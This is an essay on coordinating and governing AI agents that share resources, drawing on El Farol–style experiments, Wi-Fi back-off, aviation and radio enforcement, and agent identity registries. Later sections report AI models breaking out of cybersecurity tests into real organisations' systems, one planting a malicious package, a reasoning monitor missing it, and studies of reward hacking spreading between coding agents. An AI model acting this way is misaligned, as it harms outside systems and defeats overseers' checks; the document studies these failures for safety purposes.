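Mori and Johnson's February 2026 experiment is a version of the El Farol bar problem, a puzzle in economics about a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too full. In each round, three or four language-model agents separately decided whether to request one unit from a system that could supply one or two. They knew the capacity, the number of agents and the demand in recent rounds, but they could not communicate. An agent gained a point for requesting when there was room or for holding back when there was an overload, and otherwise lost a point. There were 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds.

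With four agents and two units, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. If each agent had requested a unit at random with probability C/N, the number of units divided by the number of agents, the figure would have been 31.25%. With three agents and one unit, the same rule gives 25.9%. In that set-up, the outcome depended heavily on the personality the prompt assigned. Cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds and optimists in 89%.

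The coin is a demanding standard, because the prompt told agents to maximise their own points rather than to protect the system. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these aims differ. With three agents and one unit, a fair coin earns the most points of any coin, but it overloads the system in half of all rounds. With four agents and two units, if each agent chose independently and none could gain by changing its own odds, each would make a request about 65% of the time and the system would be overloaded in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did slightly better than that, so their result may reflect the scoring more than their reasoning. Only the larger models did clearly worse than 57%.

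The experiment also gives little support to the idea that correlated choices caused the overloads. Four independent agents that each made a request 74% of the time would produce the larger models' overload rate of 72.5%. Choices were only weakly correlated in the groups for which Mori and Johnson report correlations, so the agents may simply have made requests too often.

The 72.5% overload rate and the reported request rates also can't describe the same runs. An overload takes requests from at least three of the four agents, so if 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, the average agent must have made requests in at least 54% of all rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models in a cluster that averaged only 21%.

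The groups were tiny too, and the models are now old. Mori and Johnson themselves warn that model size may not explain the gap, because the runs also differed in personalities and in how the researchers added randomness.

A month later, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reported a similar game with seven agents and capacities from one to six. Johnson used very small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, because the intended application was software that runs on cars or medical devices without a reliable connection. Each model predicted the next demand figure from the recent ones rather than reasoning about the game, and outside code turned the prediction into a probability of requesting.

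Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. At Level 1, agents decide with a coin weighted to match the capacity. Level 2 uses identical models that adjust by trial and error, Level 3 uses different models that don't adjust, and Level 4 uses different models that do. Level 5 also lets agents form "tribes" with others that behave like them. When capacity was below about half the population, Level 1 caused the fewest overloads. Above half, Levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overloads. The crossover stayed near half with 11 and 15 agents.

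Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps. But Level 1 contains no language model, and its coin depends on two numbers that agents at the other levels don't know, the capacity and the number of agents. A calculation with seven coins shows how much this matters.

| Capacity | Overload with coins weighted to match capacity | Overload with fair coins |
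|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins ignore capacity, yet they produce the same crossover, between three and four. The Level 5 agents behaved much like them. They overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds when capacity was one, and only three or four of them requested on average when capacity was plentiful. Much of their success in the latter case therefore came from leaving capacity unused. Johnson's results are better evidence for setting request rates according to capacity than for or against sophisticated agents.

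### Tests with current models

Three University of Tokyo studies from autumn 2026 used newer models and isolated the effect of shared information more directly. In the first, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini choose repeatedly between two identical roads. The average trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and approaches 100 if they all choose the same road. If each agent chose independently by coin flip, the average would be 60.8 minutes.

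When agents knew only their own past trips, nearly all of them changed roads every morning, and the average trip took 96 minutes. A tip naming the road that had been less crowded cut the average to 64. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers might follow the tip, about 96% of agents stayed on the crowded road and the average rose to 95 minutes, although any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Groups of people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split between the roads. The behavior of two other model families changed in the same direction as GPT's, but their agents did not get stuck on one road.

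Anticipating what others will do, as one might hope a considerate agent would, made things worse here because every agent anticipated the same thing. Giving the agents different information helped. In a further test, traffic flowed best when 12 of the 50 agents received the warning and the others received the previous day's travel times.

The second study, *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), tested whether models can supply their own randomness. It put agents in groups of four and gave each group the goal of having a third of its members take part in a task. When all four prompts contained the same long identifier, 91% of groups using GPT-6 Sol and 88% using Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous. If the agents had chosen independently, about a fifth of the groups would have been unanimous. The models behaved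 as if they read the identifier as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of its range. This rule gives roughly the right participation rate over many identifiers, but it leads agents with the same identifier to make the same choice.

Giving each agent its own identifier fixed this only if the identifiers were fully random. One common kind of identifier begins with its creation time, which currently puts all such identifiers in the lowest third of the range, and about 95% of agents given them took part. The researchers also explicitly told agents to take part at random with probability 1/3, independently of the others. With a shared identifier, 61% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups were still unanimous. But when each agent received its own random number, agents running the three models tested took part exactly when the number was below 1/3, in all 768 answers.

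The third study, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), comes closest to a real service failure. Nine agents each have one job and one last chance to submit it. Server A has just recovered and can do six jobs, while server B can do two. An outdated status report still lists A as down, but every agent sees a record that A has just completed a job. Agents running GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent practically all their requests to A, so about six jobs were done and B stood almost idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B and averaged 4.9 jobs. If each agent had independently chosen A with probability 0.74, the average would have been 7.4 jobs.

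Telling agents how many others were waiting didn't solve the problem. Giving each agent a different random number, without saying how to use it, raised the average to 7.25 jobs for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini. Giving the whole group the same number left Sol's average at 5.1. Claude Haiku ignored the numbers until it was given a rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and the rest to A. Haiku and Sol both followed that rule exactly and averaged 7.46 jobs. GPT-6 Luna did not benefit from the rule in the same way, so putting a rule in the prompt isn't always enough.

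These experiments cover two roads or two servers, and each group used a single model. Ezaki and colleagues also found that sending everyone to A does no harm when A has room for all the jobs or there is time for another attempt. Even so, the results go well beyond the two earlier studies by reproducing the synchrony with current models, including some that reason before answering, and showing that different inputs reduce it in some of these models.

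More information about other agents doesn't reliably help either. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran six games with ten agents and varied how many of the others' past choices each could see. In their version of the El Farol game, groups tended to do worse the more their agents saw. The model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, is small and old, but the result agrees with the road experiment. Wi-Fi listening is different because a device checks whether the channel is busy now, not what its neighbours did earlier.

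### Back-off for failed requests

The simplest use of Wi-Fi's method is to decide when an agent should resend a failed request. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, moved 100 simultaneous conversations to a backup AI provider with a strict rate limit. When the software retried at fixed intervals, the requests kept arriving together and locked all the conversations out of the backup. Lengthening the waits and adding a random delay solved the problem. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, which makes this kind of software. They call the remedy "necessary and sufficient", which their test can't establish. But fixed waits should fail this way, for the same reason that two radios with identical waits keep colliding.

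The result is also relevant to HiveMind, the program that manages requests from agents sharing one account. Agyemang and colleagues warn that agents' own retries would arrive together, which seems right if the agents wait a fixed time before retrying, but not if their waits are well randomised.

HiveMind's formula doubles the main part of the wait after each failure, but the random part always spans one base interval, so agents that fail together also retry close together. Suppose the base interval is one second and 100 agents fail at once for the same reason, when the main wait has reached 8 seconds. They all retry between 8 and 9 seconds later, so the service receives 100 requests in one second. If each agent instead drew its whole wait at random from 0 to 8 seconds, as a Wi-Fi device would, the service would receive about 12 requests a second. HiveMind can use the narrower spread because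 it also caps the number of requests in progress. A designer who copied the formula without the cap would get much less protection.

### Rule or judgement

A fixed rule outside the model is safer than the model's judgement for deciding when to send a request or which of several equivalent servers to use. The software can draw a separate random number for each agent and act on it directly. The result then doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt or on an identifier that agents happen to share, and engineers can test the rule by simulating thousands of copies. The Tokyo experiments suggest that most models can follow a random number they are given but are poor at generating one themselves.

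The model's judgement is still useful for other decisions, such as whether a request is worth making, whether a delay would ruin the task, and when to give up. It might also propose better settings for the rule. For a weighted coin, somebody has to supply the capacity and the number of agents, and if both change by the hour, yesterday's odds could be worse than none. Back-off needs neither figure, because the agent simply slows down after each failure.

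Random rules also waste some capacity. In the two-server experiment, agents choosing independently could complete at most 7.4 jobs on average, while a coordinator that assigned each job could complete eight every time. So when one owner runs all the agents, a central limit on how many run at once is usually better. Back-off is most useful when the agents' owners have no common coordinator, including on the open web.

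An agent's owner can gain by cheating on back-off, the random wait before sending. If an honest device picks at random from 16 time slots and a cheating device always takes the first, the cheating device sends first 15 times out of 16 and the two collide the other time. The honest device never sends first, and doubling its range after each collision puts it further behind. Certification makes this kind of cheating difficult with radios, but nobody certifies the software that sends an agent's requests. An owner can shorten the waits, and a model that can write and run its own code might bypass them without being told to. If that worked, other agents might copy it.

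Owners can guard against the model breaking the rule by putting the rule in a gateway that the agent can't alter. The service can guard against owners by choosing a random wait for each refused client, telling the client how long it is, and rejecting any request that arrives sooner. The service then doesn't have to trust the client to wait, but it must be able to recognise the client when it returns.

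## Registration, monitoring and enforcement

A service that rejects early retries only has to recognise the same client a few seconds later. To fine somebody or withdraw a permission, an authority also has to know who is responsible for the client. Aviation and radio regulators keep registers for this purpose, and require marks or signals that can be traced to an entry in the register.

### Who answers for an aircraft or a transmitter

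Under the Chicago Convention, an aircraft has the nationality of the country that registers it, and it can't be registered in two countries at once. It displays its registration mark on the outside, and its transponder sends an address unique to that aircraft. Either can be traced to the registered owner. The pilot, the airline and the aircraft each need a separate certificate, so the FAA can suspend the certificate of a pilot who breaks a rule while the aircraft flies with another crew, or ground the aircraft if the fault lies in maintenance.

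Nobody can read a mark on a small drone from the ground. The FAA therefore requires most drones to broadcast an identifier by radio, under its Remote ID rule, which it has enforced since March 2024. The signal also gives the drone's position, height and speed, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive it, but only the FAA can match the identifier to an owner, and it shares that information with the police. An officer can often find the pilot without looking up a name. If an owner has switched off the transmitter, the missing signal is at least a reason to investigate.

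A spectrum licence names its holder, and broadcasters and amateur operators must also transmit their call signs at regular intervals. Nobody registers the owners of Wi-Fi routers. A code on the router identifies only the company that got the model approved. The FCC can use the code to stop sales of a model that breaks the rules, but not to find the household where one is causing interference.

### Checking a drone against its plan

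In drone traffic management, the service supplier compares the drone's reported position with the blocks of airspace in its plan. Under F3548-21, the standard the Dallas suppliers follow, each plan has a state that other suppliers can see. A plan is "accepted" once it passes the checks and "activated" when the flight begins. If the drone leaves its blocks, the plan becomes "nonconforming" and the supplier warns neighbouring suppliers.

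If a drone gets back inside its blocks, its plan returns to the "activated" state. If it doesn't get back within a limited time, the plan becomes "contingent", and the blocks added when it strayed stay in place until the flight ends.

Suppose a drone is flying down the middle of a block of airspace 60 metres wide when a fault makes it drift sideways at 3 metres a second. It crosses the edge after ten seconds, and a minute later it is 180 metres outside. The longer the operator waits in the hope of regaining control, the more airspace the neighbours have to avoid.

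A drone's reported position normally comes from its own equipment. If its satellite receiver is wrong by 200 metres, the supplier may see nothing wrong with the flight. The Remote ID broadcast may repeat the error, because it can use the same receiver. An independent check needs radar, a camera, or ground stations that locate the signal's source.

### Finding an interfering transmitter

Radio regulators use that last method to find transmitters whose owners want to stay hidden. In April 2013, a mobile phone company told the FCC that its towers along a highway near Tampa were experiencing interference during the morning and evening rush hours. FCC agents went there in May and traced the signal to one car within three days. The driver had been using a jammer to stop other motorists from talking on their phones, and he said he had done so for 16 to 24 months. The FCC fined him $48,000.

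A directional antenna shows which way a signal is coming from, and the lines from two antennas cross at the transmitter. An error of 2 degrees shifts the estimated position by about 350 metres at a distance of 10 kilometres, and by 3.5 metres at 100 metres. Field agents therefore find the rough area first, then drive closer and measure again. Receivers with synchronised clocks can also locate a transmitter by comparing when its signal reached each of them. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a difference of that length means the transmitter is 300 metres closer to one receiver than to the other.

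The FCC often begins with a warning. If that fails, it proposes a fine, considers the accused party's reply and then issues an order. Since 2020, it has been able to fine pirate broadcasters up to $100,000 a day and $2 million in total, before adjustments for inflation. Losing a licence would hurt a phone company more than most fines would, because its network is worthless without a licence.

The Tampa case shows a strength and a weakness of enforcement by complaint. Once investigators were looking, the jammer was easy to find because its signal could be traced, but for more than a year nobody had connected the dropped calls with deliberate jamming.

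### Reports without blame

Complaints also miss mistakes that happen to do no harm. On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a ridge after its crew and the controllers understood a clearance differently, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the other airline.

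The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread warnings about safety problems. Pilots, controllers and others send accounts of errors and near misses to NASA, whose analysts may call back with questions. NASA then removes the details that identify the reporter and publishes what others could learn from. The FAA pays for the system but may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it another way.

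NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System because few pilots would admit errors to the FAA, which can take away their certificates. The FAA waives some penalties for people who report, in order to learn about errors it would otherwise never discover. The reports are poor evidence of how common an error is, since people choose what to report.

Accident investigation follows a similar principle. Under ICAO's standards, its sole objective is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The NTSB can demand evidence but can't fine anyone, and American law bars the use of its findings on cause in lawsuits for damages. The NTSB is independent of the FAA because investigators sometimes have to criticise the FAA, as they did after the Washington collision.

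A prosecutor tries to establish who broke the law, while an investigator also wants to know why an ordinary mistake was enough to cause a disaster. Witnesses will tell the investigator less if they think the prosecutor will hear it. Keeping the two inquiries separate doesn't give anyone immunity. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the company that controlled the airspace over Überlingen.

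### Right of way for aircraft that broadcast

Current US rules require small drones to give way to all crewed aircraft. Under the FAA's proposed rules for flights beyond the operator's sight, much of that protection would depend on whether the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position.

The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), which reopened the proposal for comment, summarises the scheme. A drone would yield to any crewed aircraft broadcasting its location through ADS-B Out, the standard system, or an approved alternative. It would also yield to crewed aircraft, broadcasting or not, in the controlled airspace around larger airports, over the most densely populated areas, and when they are taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. Elsewhere, a pilot who wasn't broadcasting would have to keep out of the drone's way.

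This suits drone companies because a receiver for these broadcasts is small and cheap, while equipment that can detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting is heavier and more expensive. The proposal would still require the detection equipment over the densest areas and around larger airports.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the original proposal discussed right of way. Pilots object that they can't give way to something they can't see. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to notice another aircraft, recognise the danger and turn away. An aircraft flying at 100 knots covers about 640 metres in that time, and at that distance a drone one metre wide looks about as big as a one-millimetre dot at arm's length. Commenters also complained that rules varying from place to place would confuse people. A pilot whose transmitter failed could lose the right of way without knowing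 it, and the FAA has asked about devices that warn of a fault.

Many commenters wanted to require broadcasting at low altitude, preferably with cheap portable devices. A smaller group replied that drone operators are the newcomers and should pay more of the cost. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but rejected the idea as too expensive and burdensome. In January 2026, it reopened the comment period for 14 days to ask which devices were available and whether they could keep a pilot anonymous.

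The pilots have the better argument on safety, because a duty to give way is useless if the person who has it can't carry it out. It is still reasonable to make some benefits depend on visibility. An online service could guarantee capacity to agents that identify themselves and serve unidentified ones only when it has room to spare. This wouldn't require anyone to avoid something they can't see. The service would need a way to avoid mistaking people who use it directly for unidentified agents.

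### What an agent could carry

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose several tools for tracing agents and managing their traffic. One is identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The name needn't be public, since an intermediary could hold it and release it under set conditions, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation.

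Certification would attach verifiable claims to an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy it has, and whether it deletes sensitive information after use. An agent ID would uniquely identify one running copy of an agent, which has its own history and tools. The ID could link to the certificates and the responsible owner.

Suppose an agent orders office chairs from an online shop. Its ID could link to a certificate showing that it may spend up to £500, and to an intermediary that knows who the buyer is. If it starts two more agents to compare prices, their IDs could name it as their parent. As Chan and colleagues point out, an ordinary login token can't link these activities because it works at only one service. Internet addresses are also unreliable for this, since they change and several users may share one. An agent's address may lead an investigator only to a rented computer,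 whereas a radio signal can be followed to a car.

Agent channels would give agents a separate entrance to a service. If malicious text began spreading from agent to agent, the service could close that entrance and keep serving people. The service could attract agents to the channel with higher rate limits. In 2025, Chan and colleagues thought agents would also choose the channel because websites designed for people were difficult for agents to use, but warned that this advantage might not last. Separating the traffic is also difficult because an agent can write an ordinary program to do its work.

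All these tools have drawbacks. Attackers could steal an ID or use it to pick out valuable targets, and whistleblowers have good reasons to stay anonymous. Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite a study which found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. For an agent, a claim such as "runs with a £500 limit" is much safer to certify than "will behave well", because the payment system can enforce the limit.

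### The price of a new identity

A ban on an AI agent can be easier to evade than the loss of an airline's certificate, because the agent's owner can often copy its instructions and memory into a new account.

Suppose a service catches one cheating agent in five, and each agent gains £2 by cheating. If the service bans those it catches and a new account costs a penny, the ban costs a cheating agent's owner a fifth of a penny on average. If cheating gains g and the chance of being caught is p, the penalty has to be larger than g/p to deter cheating, which is £10 here. The service could take a refundable deposit of more than £10 from each account. Honest owners would get it back, but a company that started 10,000 agents for a few minutes each would have to deposit over £100,000.

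It makes more sense for an agent's owner to pay one deposit and accept one overall limit than for each copy of the agent to have its own allowance, which would let the owner get more capacity by making more copies. Each copy still needs its own ID, because if 1,000 copies share one and a copy malfunctions, the service can't tell which it was and has to stop them all. Aviation similarly gives each aircraft its own registration mark and issues a separate certificate to the airline that flies it.

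Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a registry designed at a workshop that August. The owner registers the agent with a third party, which gives it a pseudonymous identifier. A service can ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or ask for details from the agent's profile, such as its model and permissions. If the agent causes harm, the registry can disclose the owner's identity through a legal process. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate. They also want the system to track agents that split, merge or copy themselves, with lifespans ranging from 20 milliseconds to 20 years.

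The identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means that an agent shows a different one to each service. This protects customers, because a pharmacy and a bank can't combine their records about the same agent. But if both catch the agent cheating, only the registry can tell that they caught the same one.

Foreign agents are a harder problem. A country can inspect a foreign aircraft when it lands, or forbid it to land, but a foreign agent can send requests without ever entering the country. The service receiving those requests can still protect itself, without police in the other country, by refusing any agent whose registry it doesn't trust. But registries that compete for customers may be tempted to check very little, as TRUSTe did, and someone has to decide which ones deserve recognition.

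### Who should build the registers

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan argues that companies will build most of these tools because users want agents they can control, and websites want to keep out spam and let paying customers in. Governments may lack the technical skill, and people may avoid a government system for fear of surveillance or censorship. The one task that clearly needs government is letting private systems check official identity documents.

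The case for a larger public role is strongest where the benefits go to people who aren't customers, since buyers rarely choose an agent for making the whole system safer. Chan notes that American regulators standardised emergency halts in stock trading only after the 1987 crash. Private providers might also favour their own agents or make it hard to transfer a good record to a competitor. For now, Chan thinks governments should watch for these problems and bring companies together to write standards.

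This seems right for tools that help an agent buy things. It is less convincing for tracing harm, because traceability mainly benefits an agent's potential victims, and an owner who plans to cause damage won't register voluntarily. Strong rules for a few activities, such as opening a bank account, would probably do more good than a weak register of every agent.

The US government's work is still at an early stage. NIST launched it on 17 February 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme's main page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), lists the aims as industry-led standards, open protocols and research. The guidelines are to be voluntary.

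The most relevant work is a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked basic questions, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference page *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

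Those responses raised the problem of people sharing their own passwords with agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, warns that this lets the agent impersonate the person, so no one can tell from the records which of them acted. It recommends giving each agent its own credentials, tied to the user. Companies can already do much of this with existing standards, but a shop has little control over its customers' agents. The post concludes that the secure method also has to be the easy one. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

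In November, the project was still inviting comments. Its current page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the responses and an online resource hub, and now uses "SI" (for "super intelligence") instead of "AI". NCCoE was still using feedback to decide the project's scope and whether to build a demonstration. The government hasn't solved the problem internally either. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing agents' identities.

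### Four tests that reached real systems

Even a perfect ID helps only if somebody notices when an agent leaves its authorised area. In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which nobody noticed for months. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the models access, and they entered the systems of real organisations. The prompts also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

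The models responded differently to evidence that the outside systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the test. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It put a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems ran it. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

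Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the incidents were discovered. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test, and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach hadn't detected anything. A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August, when Anthropic was collecting records for outside investigators. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

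The repository's automatic security removed the malicious package after about an hour, and needed no information about who had uploaded it or why. An agent ID might have helped the repository's operators work out whom to contact, but the model had registered an account with no visible link to Anthropic, which shows that an identity is of little use when anyone can create one.

Cutting the test environments off from the internet, as intended, would have made the largest difference. Anthropic believes it would have prevented all of the incidents. A clearer prompt would probably have helped in some cases, since Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Unlike a closed connection, though, a prompt depends on how the model interprets it.

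Monitoring has the same weakness when it relies on the agent's own account. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' written reasoning after the fact, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it wrongly concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Similarly, a supplier that sees only the position reported by a faulty drone may conclude that the flight is going to plan. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

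Complete isolation isn't always possible because some agents need the internet for their work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after British government testers had deliberately given it access. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, with traffic passing through a monitored gateway. It also tells developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes.

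The guidance covers near misses as well as incidents, a practice borrowed from accident prevention, and recommends notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Its definition of a "control incident" excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. That distinction is useful for studying models, but a reporting system should also accept reports of those actions, because the victim of an intrusion usually can't tell whether the agent was tricked. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could report on each other, with some protection against floods of false reports. They also note that confidential reporting, as in aviation, might make companies less afraid of damaging their reputations.

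In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After further investigation, it had concluded by September that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. It has hired METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate, with wide access to records and staff. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and Anthropic says METR can have as long as it needs, but any extension requires the company's consent. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) doesn't need an airline's consent to continue an investigation.

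## How AI agents differ from aircraft and radios

The NTSB's powers come from the law, but no legal authority covers open networks of AI agents as a whole. That gap weakens every mechanism borrowed from aviation and radio, including investigation. AI agents also differ from aircraft and radios in what they share, how they influence each other, how precisely anyone can state what they may do, and what their owners can gain by breaking the rules.

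### What agents share

Permission to use airspace or spectrum is useful because one party's use can crowd out another's, engineers can estimate capacity, and software can detect conflicts in advance by comparing heights, times or frequencies. Some of the resources that AI agents share meet these conditions far better than others.

| Resource | Does one agent's use leave less for others? | Can anyone measure the capacity? | Can software recognise a conflict in advance? |
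|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if agents state how much they need |
| Online services | Only near capacity | Mostly, though requests vary in cost | Partly, from forecasts of demand |
| Code repositories | Only when merging | Yes, in merges per day | Partly, by testing the combined code |
| Physical space | Yes | Yes | Yes, from planned positions and times |
| Markets | Sometimes | Poorly | Rarely, because rival bids are normal |
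| Human attention | Yes | Roughly, in hours | Poorly, because the time needed depends on the content |
| Public information | No, but checking it takes work | No | Rarely |

Of the resources AI agents share, computing power best fits the air traffic and spectrum models. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five agents that share a server with a budget of 20 teraflops, a measure of computing speed. Each agent does its task better with more computing power, but if their combined demand passes a threshold, the server cuts everyone's allocation. An equal share is 4 teraflops, so if each agent asks for 5, a coordinator can add up the requests before any work starts and see that the total of 25 exceeds the budget.

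Physical resources such as charging points are nearly as easy. Johnson argues that the ratio of capacity to agents, which decided the results in that study, can be known before any agent ships. That is true for a manufacturer that supplies every device in a building, but less true on a public road, where competitors' devices also operate.

Human attention is scarce but hard to ration precisely. If a programmer spends six hours a day reviewing code and each change takes five minutes, the limit is 72 changes a day. Ten agents that each submit 12 changes a day would add 48 to the backlog daily. But a five-line change may take a minute or an hour to check, and nobody knows which until they have read it. The shortage is also easy to miss, because an overloaded reviewer may approve changes with less care instead of returning errors as an overloaded server does.

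In markets, keeping agents apart can itself do harm. If two shops' agents avoided each other by dividing up the customers, they would be running a cartel. Reid and colleagues warn that pricing agents can settle on high prices without being instructed to, and sometimes without detectable communication. A coordinator that treated competing offers as conflicts to resolve would make this problem worse.

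Any number of agents can read a web page without using it up. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an argument by Hess and Ostrom that information still resembles other shared resources, because people have to store it, organise it and check its quality. Agents can overwhelm the volunteers who check edits to an online encyclopedia. A limit on edits would protect those volunteers, but it would not stop thousands of agents from reading and repeating a single false edit.

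Although this objection rules out a single regime for everything agents do, a regime could still cover computing, online services and code repositories. These resources have caused the clearest shortages so far, and permissions work fairly well for them.

### Influence through messages

Aircraft endanger each other mainly by being in the same place, but AI agents can also pass on bad habits, and one file can be enough to do it. Pilots pick up habits from each other too, as the casual use of "traffic in sight" around Washington suggests, but this usually takes years.

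Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check without properly doing the task. Vaid registered the design and predictions of each experiment beforehand. Each agent got a programming problem with one wrong visible test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

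Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' submissions, which software labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Telling agents the rule for acceptance had an effect even without an example to copy. Lone agents that were told how acceptance worked cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that had an empty record and weren't told this cheated in 4 of 68.

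Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still copied it when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. In networks where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

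The experiments that changed only the label are strong evidence that a record of accepted work can spread cheating, but weaker evidence about agents in general, because 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The faulty tests also made it impossible to succeed honestly, which is unusual in ordinary work.

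Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found nearly the opposite ranking of companies from Vaid's. They trained small models until they cheated, then showed other agents the code from those models that had passed the tests. After seeing ten examples from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they involved different model versions and methods of cheating, but a buyer can't assume that one company's models will always resist.

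Hu and colleagues also analyse when cheating dies out. In a simplified version, each agent sees k earlier submissions that passed, and a small share x of these are cheats, so a fraction of about kx of the agents see one cheat. If a fraction θ of those agents copy it, and a fraction u of all agents solve the problem honestly, the share of cheats is multiplied by about kθ/u each round. With k = 5 and θ = 10%, the share falls to about 0.6 times its previous level each round if 80% of agents solve the problem honestly, but grows 2.5-fold if only 20% do. This fits the experiments, in which honest solutions usually diluted the cheats on the full set of tasks, but cheating persisted in several groups on hard tasks after the original cheater had left.

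A code tower like the one described earlier would prevent agents from overwriting each other's work, but it would not stop them from cheating on tests. It could even help a cheat spread, because it merges any code that passes the tests, and every other agent can then read that code. Vaid suggests running hidden tests before the system labels anything accepted.

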